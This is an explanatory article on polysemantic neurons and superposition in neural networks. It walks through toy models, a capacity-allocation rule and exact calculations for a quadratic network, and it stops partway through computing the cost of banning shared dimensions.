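# Polysemantic neurons as an efficient use of capacity, and the cost of forcing one meaning per unit

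## Features, neurons and why one neuron often serves several features

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a very small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages a browser sends to a web server. Image networks also have polysemantic neurons. One in Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

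A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Small experiments usually use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. People who want to know how a network reaches its answers would like to label each neuron with its meaning and then read the weights between neurons as a wiring diagram. The citations-and-Korean neuron has no single meaning to label. A high activation could mean any of four things, and a strong weight from this neuron to a later one could carry any of them.

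Polysemanticity also makes features harder to find. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the small model's training data, and the model does distinguish it. But when Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons whose twenty strongest examples included any Arabic script, they found only one neuron, with one such example. The neuron that tracks Arabic script best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team could recover the feature only by combining many neurons, 27 of them with sizeable coefficients. Anyone who examined the layer's 512 neurons one at a time would probably conclude that the model has nothing specific to Arabic script.

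One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has many more properties worth tracking than neurons, and it predicts better if the rare and minor properties share neurons than if it leaves them out. If this is right, a network limited to one meaning per neuron needs more neurons or makes worse predictions.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or computes, such as "inside a quotation" or "written in Arabic script". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes, for instance, an arbitrary mixture of cat and car. "Any property that humans understand" excludes properties that a network might discover before we do. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently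 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. This definition also partly assumes the economic explanation, since it implies that features would stop sharing neurons in a wide enough network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "feature" for the structure inside the network that corresponds to a concept. It is easier to use separate terms, with "feature" for the property and "direction" for the pattern of activations that represents it.

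A monosemantic unit responds to only one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a polysemantic neuron's activation alters the network's behaviour for each of the concepts. This stricter definition is useful because standard measures can count one feature as two. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines neurons that fire for both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank", which standard measures count as two concepts. Often the neuron is responding to the word form itself. Across models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. Some of the polysemanticity reported in the literature is therefore a response to a single spelling.

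### Rotated directions and overlapping directions

The state of a layer with two neurons is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as a point in a plane. A feature's direction is an arrow in that plane, and a feature present at strength x adds x times its arrow to the state. A later layer can read the feature back by projecting the state onto the arrow, which means multiplying the two pairs of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

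When feature A has the arrow (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1), each neuron is monosemantic. If both arrows are turned by 45 degrees, A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond whenever either feature appears, so both are polysemantic. The information is still intact, because when A alone is present, projecting onto A's arrow gives 1 and projecting onto B's gives 0. Turning the arrows back would make both neurons monosemantic again without adding a third.

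Neurons also serve several features when there are more features than dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours, represented by arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane: red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron changes with all three colours and the second with green and blue. No rotation can give each colour its own neuron, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular arrows. When only red is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for red and −½ each for green and blue. The false readings for green and blue are interference, the error that arises when features that share dimensions affect one another's readings.

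This second arrangement is called superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a condition that earlier definitions did not make precise. The arrows must overlap, and one decoder (a fixed rule for reading features back) must also recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The colours meet this condition when they appear one at a time, because a ReLU after the projection turns each −½ into zero and makes the reading exact. But if all three colours appear at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as for no colour, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

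So everything depends on how often features coincide. Shi and colleagues work this out for the smallest possible case, two features and one neuron. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network can give the neuron to the first feature and report the second as always absent. Its expected squared error is then p. Or it can share, with the first feature pushing the neuron up by 1 and the second pushing it down by 1. Reading the positive part as the first feature and the negative part as the second is correct unless both are present. In that case they cancel and the decoder misses both, which gives an expected error of 2p². For features present one time in a hundred, that is 0.0002 against 0.01, a fifty-fold difference. At p = ½ the two errors are equal, and above it sharing is the worse choice. (A decoder that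 guesses the average value of the neglected feature does a little better than p, so the comparison slightly flatters sharing.)

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows the rotated and overlapping arrows side by side. In both drawings, each neuron receives input from both features, so knowing only what activates the neurons isn't enough to tell which drawing applies. Barez and colleagues therefore call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have neurons to spare. This uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how many extra neurons a network would need to have one meaning per unit, because separating two rotated features takes none, while separating the three colours takes a third neuron.

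### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up data with known features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the feature sparsity, so a high S means rare features. Each feature i also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its error in the loss, the number that training minimizes.

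The network has to copy its input through a bottleneck, a middle layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², added up over the inputs

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The model recovers the features using the transpose of W and adds a learned constant, b, to each output.

How the network represents five features of unequal importance in two dimensions depends on their sparsity, S. When every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it drops only the least important feature and arranges the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon.

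The ReLU is what makes this possible. Without it, the network keeps the m most important features however rare they are. Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the loss of the linear version:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over pairs of different features

The first sum shrinks as features get full-length arrows, which is the benefit of representing them. The second grows as arrows overlap, which is interference. In the linear version, the benefit of an additional feature never exceeds the interference it adds. The ReLU changes this balance. When features are rare, nearly all of the loss comes from inputs with one feature or none. On an input where only feature i is present, at strength 1, the interference with feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero whenever the two arrows point away from each other. A negative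 b also removes the interference from small positive overlaps, though it shrinks the outputs for features that are present as well.

A feature can thus be ignored, share a dimension, or have a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes for two features in one dimension. They found sharp boundaries between the outcomes as they varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first and made both features rarer.

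### A toy model that computes

The bottleneck network stores features, but it has no neurons in a strict sense. One can rotate its middle layer and undo the rotation afterwards, and the network behaves exactly as before, so it means little to ask what one coordinate responds to. Putting a ReLU on the middle layer fixes the axes. Copying doesn't need that ReLU, however, and training tends to find ways to neutralise it. Elhage and colleagues therefore changed the task to one that does need it, the absolute value of every feature. Features now range from −1 to 1 when present, and the network is

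h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

If neurons don't share features, a network needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of each feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training finds exactly this solution. The main experiment has 100 features and only 40 neurons, and each feature is 0.8 times as important as the one before. The neurons changed when the features became rarer.

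| Chance that a feature is present (1 − S) | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | All monosemantic |
| 0.3 | Still monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | More polysemantic neurons, beside monosemantic ones |
| 0.003 | The polysemantic neurons take on more features |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

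The team judged the degree of polysemanticity by eye from plots of the weights, so the steps are approximate, but the direction of the change is clear. In the middle of the range, the most important features still tend to have their own neurons. Many of the other neurons have one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with small weights. Elhage and colleagues compare these to neurons in language models that appear to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones.

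Forty dedicated neurons can fully serve the twenty most important features. Each feature is a fifth less important than the one before, so the other eighty carry only about 1% of the total importance. Yet at a density of 0.001 no dedicated neurons remain in the network, which suggests that sharing neurons does little harm when features almost never occur together.

The weights also show one way to compute with a shared neuron. Suppose a neuron takes in feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, and sends half its activation to the output for a and twice its activation to the output for b. If b = −1 and a is absent, the activation is ½. The output for b correctly receives 1, but the output for a receives ¼ when it should receive 0. If a = 1 and b is absent, the activation is 2. The output for a correctly receives 1, but the output for b receives 4 when it should receive 0. A second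 neuron corrects this larger error by firing when a is positive and pushing the output for b far below zero, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The more damaging interference therefore falls on b, and most of it disappears when b is absent.

### Three things called sparse

The word "sparse" has three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data. Arabic script, at 0.13% of the training text, is a sparse feature. This is a fact about the inputs, and no change to the network alters it.
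- Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input.
- Weight sparsity means that most connections in the network are exactly zero. The usual measure is L0, the number of nonzero weights.

Feature sparsity makes it attractive for features to share neurons. The other two kinds of sparsity are constraints a designer can impose on a network to try to prevent sharing, and Barez and colleagues list them separately. Rare features don't guarantee rare activations. A neuron that serves fifty rare features fires when any of them is present, so it is active much more often than any one feature appears.

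### What cost means

Forcing each neuron to have one meaning can make a network less efficient in two ways. The specialised network may need more neurons, parameters or compute to reach the same loss as an ordinary one, or it may have a higher loss at the same size. Measuring either effect requires holding the loss or the size equal, because if the specialised network is both smaller and less accurate, its higher loss could be due to its size. A loss-matched comparison holds the loss equal, so the difference in size or compute shows how much more the specialised network needs.

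How much larger a monosemantic network must be depends on whether one measures neurons, parameters or compute, so an estimate of "ten times" needs to specify which. Elhage and colleagues guess that an ordinary network with n neurons performs about as well as a monosemantic one with kn neurons, where k may be large. In a standard layer, where every neuron has a weight to every input and output, k times the neurons means k times the parameters and k times the arithmetic. But designs that run only 1/k of their neurons on any one input can have k times as many neurons for a similar amount of arithmetic. A very wide layer can also have few nonzero weights.

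To measure how sharing neurons between features affects the loss, we also have to use the same data for both networks and forbid sharing in only one. The toy experiments above can't measure this effect because they make the features rarer, which changes the task. As Elhage and colleagues note, losses at different sparsities are not comparable.

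## How training divides limited capacity among features

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues drop some features, give others a dimension of their own and fit the rest into shared dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues explain this pattern as the result of allocating a layer's fixed number of dimensions among features. Each feature takes up some fraction of a dimension, and the best network allocates its dimensions where they lower the loss most. They also solved this allocation problem exactly for a small network, where the importance and rarity of the features are enough to calculate which of them share dimensions and how much of a dimension each receives.

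### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

Let Wᵢ be the arrow of feature i, which may now have any length, and let D be the number of dimensions. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator is the squared length of the feature's arrow, squared again. The denominator adds the squared overlaps with all the other arrows. A feature whose arrow is perpendicular to every other arrow has a capacity of 1, and overlaps reduce this. A feature with no arrow has a capacity of 0 by convention.

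The three colours from the previous section each overlap the other two by −½, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Together they use up the two dimensions of the plane. Two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension each have a capacity of ½ if their arrows are equally long. If the lengths are a and c, the capacities are a²/(a² + c²) and c²/(a² + c²), so the feature with the longer arrow has the larger share of the dimension.

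The capacities can never add up to more than D. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F be the matrix WWᵀ. The denominator of Cᵢ is then WᵢᵀFWᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ)

where F⁺ inverts F on the space that the arrows span. Dividing by WᵢᵀFWᵢ shows that Cᵢ is at most WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ. Added up over all features, these upper limits come to the rank of W, which is at most D.

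A network can also waste capacity. Two arrows 45 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of ⅔ each, for a total of 4/3 out of an available 2. Trained toy networks waste very little, though nobody has shown the same for a real network. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 copies of the bottleneck network from the previous section, with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and feature sparsity from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all of them, the capacities added up to about the number of dimensions, with slightly more waste when the features were very rare.

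A feature with half a dimension of capacity can still be almost fully readable, because capacity describes only how arrows overlap. When the features are uncorrelated, Cᵢ equals the squared correlation between a feature and its projected reading, before any ReLU. For two features in opposite directions, this is ½ however rare they are. But Shi and colleagues calculate that, in the previous section's example of two features and one neuron, the share of each feature's variance explained by a ReLU reading approaches 100% as the features become rarer, while the best linear reading explains half. The limit of D also does not restrict how many features a layer holds, since any number of fractions can add up to D.

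Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". Shi and colleagues point out that multiplying the numerator and denominator of Elhage and colleagues' formula by the squared length of the arrow gives the formula above. Scherlis and colleagues added the idea of treating the quantity as a budget.

### The allocation rule

Suppose features A and B each have part of a dimension. A little more capacity would lower the loss at a rate of 3 per dimension for A and 2 per dimension for B. Moving a hundredth of a dimension from B to A then lowers the loss by about 0.01. Such transfers keep lowering the loss until the two rates are equal, A has a full dimension, or B has none.

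To turn this into a rule, treat the loss L as a function of the capacities, with the arrows otherwise arranged as well as possible. The network has to minimise L while keeping every Cᵢ between 0 and 1 and the total at D. Lagrange's method handles the limit on the total by putting a price μ on capacity and minimising

L(C₁, …, C_N) + μ (Σ Cᵢ − D)

where N is the number of features. The rate at which extra capacity for feature i lowers the loss, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, is the marginal value of capacity for that feature. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero makes this marginal value equal to μ. A feature that already has no capacity, or a full dimension, can move in only one direction, so for these features the condition is an inequality. There are three cases:

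- The network ignores the feature (Cᵢ = 0). Even the first bit of capacity would be worth no more than μ.
- The feature shares dimensions with others (0 < Cᵢ < 1). Its marginal value is exactly μ.
- The feature has its own dimension (Cᵢ = 1). Even the last bit of that dimension is worth at least μ.

The requirement that the capacities add up to D determines the cutoff for marginal value. The rule also explains why Elhage and colleagues found many features with capacities of exactly 0 or exactly 1. A feature stays at 1 as long as its marginal value there is above the cutoff, so its importance can change considerably without changing its capacity. Similarly, a feature stays at 0 as long as its marginal value there is below the cutoff.

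The rule depends on two assumptions. First, giving a feature more capacity must never raise the loss, because otherwise the network might do best by leaving some capacity unused. Second, every division of D dimensions into shares between 0 and 1 must correspond to some set of arrows. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds for their formula whenever there are at least as many features as dimensions.

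The rest of the derivation does not depend on how one defines capacity, and Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition. It stretches the space until the arrows spread evenly in all directions, then takes each arrow's squared length. Under this definition, the two arrows at 45 degrees have a capacity of 1 each, compared with ⅔ under the original formula. The alternative seems more natural if the next layer can have any reading weights, since it could then separate the two features exactly. Scherlis and colleagues suspect that their alternative corresponds to the best linear reading in general, though they had not checked the algebra. The two definitions agree at the best solution of the network below.

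### Why diminishing returns lead to sharing

A division of capacity that gives every feature the same marginal value can be the best one or the worst. It is the best if each feature's marginal value falls as its capacity grows, and the worst if marginal value rises.

Two equally important features can share one dimension equally, or one of them can have all of it. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension might lower a feature's loss by 6 and the second half by only 2. Sharing then lowers the total loss by 12, while giving the whole dimension to one feature lowers it by 8. With increasing returns, the first half might lower the loss by 2 and the second half by 6, so sharing lowers the total by only 4, while a dedicated dimension still lowers it by 8. In this case, whichever feature is slightly ahead has the higher marginal value, so each further bit of capacity should go to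 that feature until it has a full dimension, and every feature ends up with either a full dimension or none.

Whether polysemantic neurons lower the loss depends on the shape of these curves. A training objective with increasing returns would produce dedicated dimensions without explicitly banning sharing. To find out what determines the shape, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network whose curves they could calculate.

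### A network that squares its inputs

The network has to compute a single number from N features:

y = Σ vᵢxᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and vᵢ is its importance. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has D neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output adds up the squares and a constant b:

ỹ = Σₐ (wₐ · x)² + b

where wₐ holds the weights of neuron a. These weights form the rows of the matrix whose columns are the feature arrows Wᵢ.

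A neuron that takes in only feature 1, with weight √v₁, produces v₁x₁² exactly. D such neurons compute D of the terms perfectly and miss the others. But a neuron can also take in two features, with weights a and c:

(a x₁ + c x₂)² = a²x₁² + c²x₂² + 2ac x₁x₂

The two squares are part of the correct output, and the product x₁x₂ is an error that is zero unless both features are present. If the features are rare, one neuron therefore gives the same output as two would on almost every input.

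For the general case, let nᵢ be the squared length of arrow Wᵢ. The error of the whole network is

ỹ − y = Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)xᵢ² + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ + b

where the sum of products runs over i ≠ j. The best constant b cancels the average error, so the expected squared error is the variance of what remains. Because the features are independent, the terms for different features and different pairs are uncorrelated, and their variances simply add up. The variance of xᵢ² is k − 1, where k, the average of xᵢ⁴, is the kurtosis. The variance of xᵢxⱼ is 1. This gives

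E[L] = (k − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum of overlaps again runs over i ≠ j, and the factor of 2 arises because each pair of features occurs twice in the error.

Scherlis and colleagues interpret the two parts of this loss in terms of correlations. The target varies with each xᵢ², and one part of the loss penalizes the network for responding to xᵢ² with the wrong strength. The other part penalizes what they call "hallucinated correlations", which arise because the output of a network with overlapping arrows varies with the products xᵢxⱼ, while the target does not. The network can reproduce more of the true correlations if it also produces some hallucinated ones, and the kurtosis determines the relative weight of the two parts.

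### How rarity raises the kurtosis

Since every feature has a variance of 1, a rare feature must take large values on the few occasions when it is present. Its fourth power is then enormous on those occasions, and this raises k. Suppose a feature is present with probability p and is then uniformly distributed between −a and a. A variance of 1 requires a = √(3/p), and the kurtosis is

k = 9/(5p)

A feature that is always present (p = 1) has k = 1.8. At p = 0.6, k is 3, the value for a normal distribution, and at p = 0.01 it is 180. For other distributions, k is also proportional to 1/p, but its value at p = 1 is different.

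A higher k increases the penalty for getting a feature's strength wrong but leaves the penalty for an overlap unchanged. At k = 3 the two parts of the loss have equal weights, and the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the importances. The closest matrix of rank D keeps the D largest importances and drops the others. The linear version of the Elhage network reaches the same solution, however rare its features are. Above k = 3, the penalty for overlaps becomes small compared with the penalty for missing features.

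To apply the allocation rule, one has to write the loss in terms of capacities. The squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ², by the definition of Cᵢ. So

E[L] = Σ [(k − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

and each feature's contribution depends only on its own length and capacity. Given a capacity, the best squared length is nᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢCᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2). The marginal value of capacity is then

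−∂L/∂Cᵢ = 2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

For k above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish, steeply when features are rare. The first small fraction of a dimension is worth (k − 1)²/4 times as much as the last, which is a factor of 100 at k = 21 and about 8,000 at k = 180. For k below 3, the denominator shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so returns increase. At k = 3, returns are constant.

Now set the marginal value equal to the price. It is convenient to write the price as μ = 2λ², since this removes the square. (Scherlis and colleagues use the letter λ both for this quantity and for the price in the general rule.) Solving for the capacity gives

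Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. For k above 3, a feature has its own dimension if its importance is at least λ. The network ignores it if its importance is at most 2λ/(k − 1). Features with importances between these two values share. The range for sharing spans a factor of (k − 1)/2, so it widens as features become rarer, from a factor of 10 at k = 21 to a factor of about 90 at k = 180. At k = 3 or less nothing is gained by sharing, and the D most important features take all the dimensions.

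For features that are uniformly distributed when present, sharing is therefore worthwhile if they are absent more than 40% of the time. Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text in the previous section's example, would have a kurtosis of about 1,400 if it behaved like one of these features. Most properties that a language model needs to track are far beyond the threshold, and the quadratic model would predict sharing for nearly all those of middling importance.

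### A worked example

Take three neurons and six features with importances of 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.05, each with a kurtosis of 21. A feature with this kurtosis appears on about one input in twelve if its values are uniformly distributed when it is present.

The most important feature should get its own dimension and the least important should get none, which leaves two dimensions for the four middle features, or half a dimension each. Putting Cᵢ = ½, vᵢ = 1 and k = 21 into the formula gives ½ = (20/λ − 2)/18, so λ = 20/11, or about 1.82. The guess holds because an importance of 10 is well above 1.82 and an importance of 0.05 is below the threshold of 2λ/20, which is about 0.18. The capacities are therefore 1, ½, ½, ½, ½ and 0.

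The four sharing features have a squared length of λ/2, or 0.91, below the target of 1. The shorter length makes the network understate these features slightly, but it also reduces the hallucinated products. The feature with its own dimension has no such products, and its squared length is exactly 10.

Changing the rarity while keeping the importances fixed gives the following allocations.

| Chance that a feature is present | Kurtosis | Importance 10 | Importance 1 (four features) | Importance 0.05 |
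|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.6 | Below 3 | 1 | 1 for two of them, 0 for the other two | 0 |
| 0.086 | 21 | 1 | 0.5 each | 0 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 1 | 0.496 each | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 1,800 | 1 | 0.494 each | 0.024 |

The least important feature starts to receive capacity once the kurtosis passes 79, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.3%. Its small share comes from the four middle features, which each lose very little. As k grows without limit, the formula approaches Cᵢ = vᵢ/λ, so the features that share capacity receive it in proportion to their importance. The most important feature keeps a full dimension at every level of rarity.

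Ignoring a feature with importance vᵢ adds (k − 1)vᵢ² to the loss in this model. Because the importance is squared, a feature with an importance of 10 matters a hundred times as much to the loss as one with an importance of 1.

### The phase diagram

Scherlis and colleagues drew a phase diagram of these outcomes for six features and three neurons. Five of the features have an importance of 1. One axis shows the importance V of the sixth feature, the other shows the rarity of all six, and the colours show the sixth feature's capacity.

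When features are common, the map has a single sharp border at V = 1. Below it the feature receives no capacity, and above it the feature has a dimension of its own. At k = 3 the border splits in two, and between the two branches the feature shares dimensions with others. At k = 21 the feature begins to receive capacity at V = 0.16 and reaches a full dimension at V = 2.2. As features become rarer, the lower border falls towards zero and the upper one levels off at V = 2.5, so a feature more than two and a half times as important as the others never shares a dimension. In general, the upper border levels off at (N − 1)/(D − 1).

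Where the border splits, the marginal value curves are all flat and equally high, so every allocation that uses all the dimensions is equally good. Scherlis and colleagues compare this point to the critical point of a physical substance, where an abrupt transition such as boiling gives way to a gradual one, though they note that the mathematics only partly matches. They also trained networks with these settings, and the measured capacities matched the calculated map.

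They then made the same kind of map for the Elhage network, using quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations in both. (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use.) In both networks, a feature of sufficiently low importance gets no capacity, rare features of similar importance share dimensions, and the capacity given to common features jumps between 0 and 1. But with three dimensions for six features, sharing is much more widespread in the Elhage network, and occurs even when one feature is orders of magnitude more important than any other. This doesn't happen in the quadratic network, or in the Elhage network when it has five dimensions for six features. So a very important feature is guaranteed its own dimension in the quadratic network, but not in general. The absolute-value network in the previous section, which had no dedicated neurons left when features were present one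 time in a thousand, also fits this pattern of wider sharing better.

Capacity in the Elhage network also tends to settle at particular fractions. In the quadratic network, a feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance grows, but in the Elhage network it stays near ½ over a large part of the map because the features form opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues saw this on a larger scale with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1 for a while and then at ½. The capacities of individual features clustered at ¾ (tetrahedra), ⅔ (triangles), ½ (opposite pairs), ⅖ (pentagons) and ⅜ (square antiprisms). They suspected that some of this regularity was peculiar to the toy model.

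Transitions are abrupt there as well. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally rare features arranged as a pentagon and made one of them rarer. At first its neighbours moved closer to it, as a smooth allocation would suggest. When it appeared about 2.5 times less often than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

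These differences probably come from the tasks. The Elhage network has to output every feature separately, so a single feature can cause false readings in all the others. The quadratic network outputs only a total. When only one feature is present, there are no products between features, so there is no interference, however the features are arranged. This model is convenient for exact calculation partly because it removes a difficulty that real networks face.

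The Elhage network can mix features even when they are common. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, without the constant b. When both features are important and usually present, their arrows can point the same way, each with a length of about 0.71, so the network stores a blend of the two. The features in that model are never negative, and without a constant the blend helps the network reproduce their averages. Scherlis and colleagues exclude this case by centring their features at zero and including a constant.

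The division of capacity also depends on the architecture. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) contains such maps for toy mixture-of-experts networks, which divide a layer into smaller networks called experts and send each input to only some of them. The experts allocated capacity differently, and in each case one expert became more monosemantic and specialised in the most important feature.

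### Small blocks and large blocks

Two networks can give every feature the same capacity and still differ greatly in how many features each neuron mixes. Scherlis and colleagues call an arrangement efficient if its capacities add up to exactly D, and they prove that the features in any efficient arrangement fall into blocks. Arrows in different blocks are perpendicular, so features interfere only within their own block. Within a block, the arrows have the same total squared length along every direction. Each block fills a whole number of dimensions, and a feature's capacity within its block is proportional to the squared length of its arrow.

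An opposite pair is a block with two features in one dimension, and the three colours are a block with three features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that five features in three dimensions often formed a triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle had a capacity of ⅔ and each in the pair had ½, whereas an even division would have given every feature ⅗. Ivanov and colleagues later derived the same block structure from the matrix F. They showed that if a network uses all its capacity, every arrow must be an eigenvector of F, and the arrows with the same eigenvalue form a group.

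A feature with its own dimension forms a block by itself. If a feature inside a larger block becomes more important, its arrow grows and turns away from the others. When its capacity reaches 1, its arrow is perpendicular to all of them and the feature becomes its own block. If its capacity falls to 0, its arrow shrinks to zero length.

How features are grouped affects how easily a person can read a network. A network could represent 1,000 equally important features in 500 dimensions as 500 opposite pairs or as a single block, and each feature would have a capacity of ½ either way. With pairs, one can choose axes so that each neuron responds to only two features, which a person could list. In a single block, most neurons would respond to many features under any choice of axes.

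The quadratic network tends to form one large block containing every feature that shares dimensions, because the capacities of features of unequal importance rarely add up to whole numbers in small groups. In the worked example at k = 21, the four middle features have half a dimension each, so they could form two pairs without increasing the loss. At k = 180 they have 0.496 each, and the least important feature has 0.014. No subset of these five capacities adds up to exactly one dimension, so the five features have to form a single block across two dimensions.

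The Elhage network nevertheless settles into small blocks. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that it does so because it needs more freedom over the lengths of its arrows. Lengths and capacities are tied together within a block, but the network can scale separate blocks independently. This doesn't help the quadratic network, because its best lengths are proportional to capacity anyway. If Scherlis and colleagues are right, a designer might be able to choose an architecture that produces small blocks, which would make neurons easier to interpret while still letting features share them.

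A feature can have a dimension to itself without having its own neuron, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the quadratic network's output, as in the bottleneck network. In the worked example, a feature with a capacity of 1 could therefore be spread over all three neurons. The formula determines how features share dimensions, but something else has to line the dimensions up with neurons.

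### What the quadratic model leaves out

In the quadratic model, the loss depends only on the features' capacities and lengths, not on which features overlap, because every pair of features occurs together equally often. In real data, some features occur together and others almost never do. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on such data and found that which features overlap matters a great deal. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where they could not interfere with each other. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room. With 20 features in ten dimensions, divided into two sets of ten that appeared together, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between features from different sets.

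When there was too little room, the network placed features that occurred together side by side or merged them into one feature that stood for both. Correlations could therefore make sharing more or less harmful than the formula suggests. Interference does less harm in a network that can pair features that never occur together than in one with independent features, but it may do more harm when all the features occur in large groups.

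Overlap can also be useful in itself. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions to save space from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. The arrangement of those features can represent the order of the days. The capacity formula counts the overlap between Monday and Tuesday the same as the overlap between two unrelated topics.

The model also assumes that all features are equally rare. Each feature's part of the loss is separate, so this assumption is easy to relax by giving feature i its own kurtosis kᵢ. A common feature with kurtosis below 3 then gets either a full dimension or none, while rarer features share the remaining capacity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies unequal frequencies in a larger toy model with 10,000 features. The loss falls as the frequencies become more unequal, because the representation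 adapts to the difference.

The restriction to one layer is harder to remove. Scherlis and colleagues expect their definition of capacity to apply to each layer of a deeper network, with a separate budget for each. But a feature's value in one layer depends on how later layers use it, so the marginal values in different layers are no longer independent.

Finally, the calculation starts from a complete list of features, and even measuring capacity is difficult without one. The denominator of the formula adds up a feature's overlaps with every other feature, and these terms are never negative, so an incomplete list can make the remaining features look more dedicated than they are.

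## What a ban on sharing costs in a model that can be solved exactly

The loss formula for the quadratic network also shows how much worse the network does if its features may not share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues did not calculate this, so the figures below are new calculations from their published formula. A ban on sharing forces every capacity to be 0 or 1. Elhage and colleagues found such a ban easy to impose on their own toy networks by penalizing the size of the middle layer's activations. The penalty gets rid of superposition but raises the loss, roughly because it removes features below some level of importance.

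### Equally important features

In the quadratic network, feature i adds

(k − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

to the expected loss, where k is the kurtosis, vᵢ the importance, nᵢ the squared length of the arrow and Cᵢ the capacity. Suppose there are N features, all with an importance of 1, and D neurons. It helps to write a = k − 1 and b = 2(N/D − 1).

Without sharing, D of the features have a dimension each and add nothing to the loss. The other N − D have no arrow, and each adds a. The loss is therefore

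a(N − D)

With sharing, the best allocation for k above 3 gives every feature the same capacity, D/N. Each feature then adds a(n − 1)² + bn². This is lowest at n = a/(a + b), where it equals ab/(a + b), so the loss is

N · ab/(a + b)

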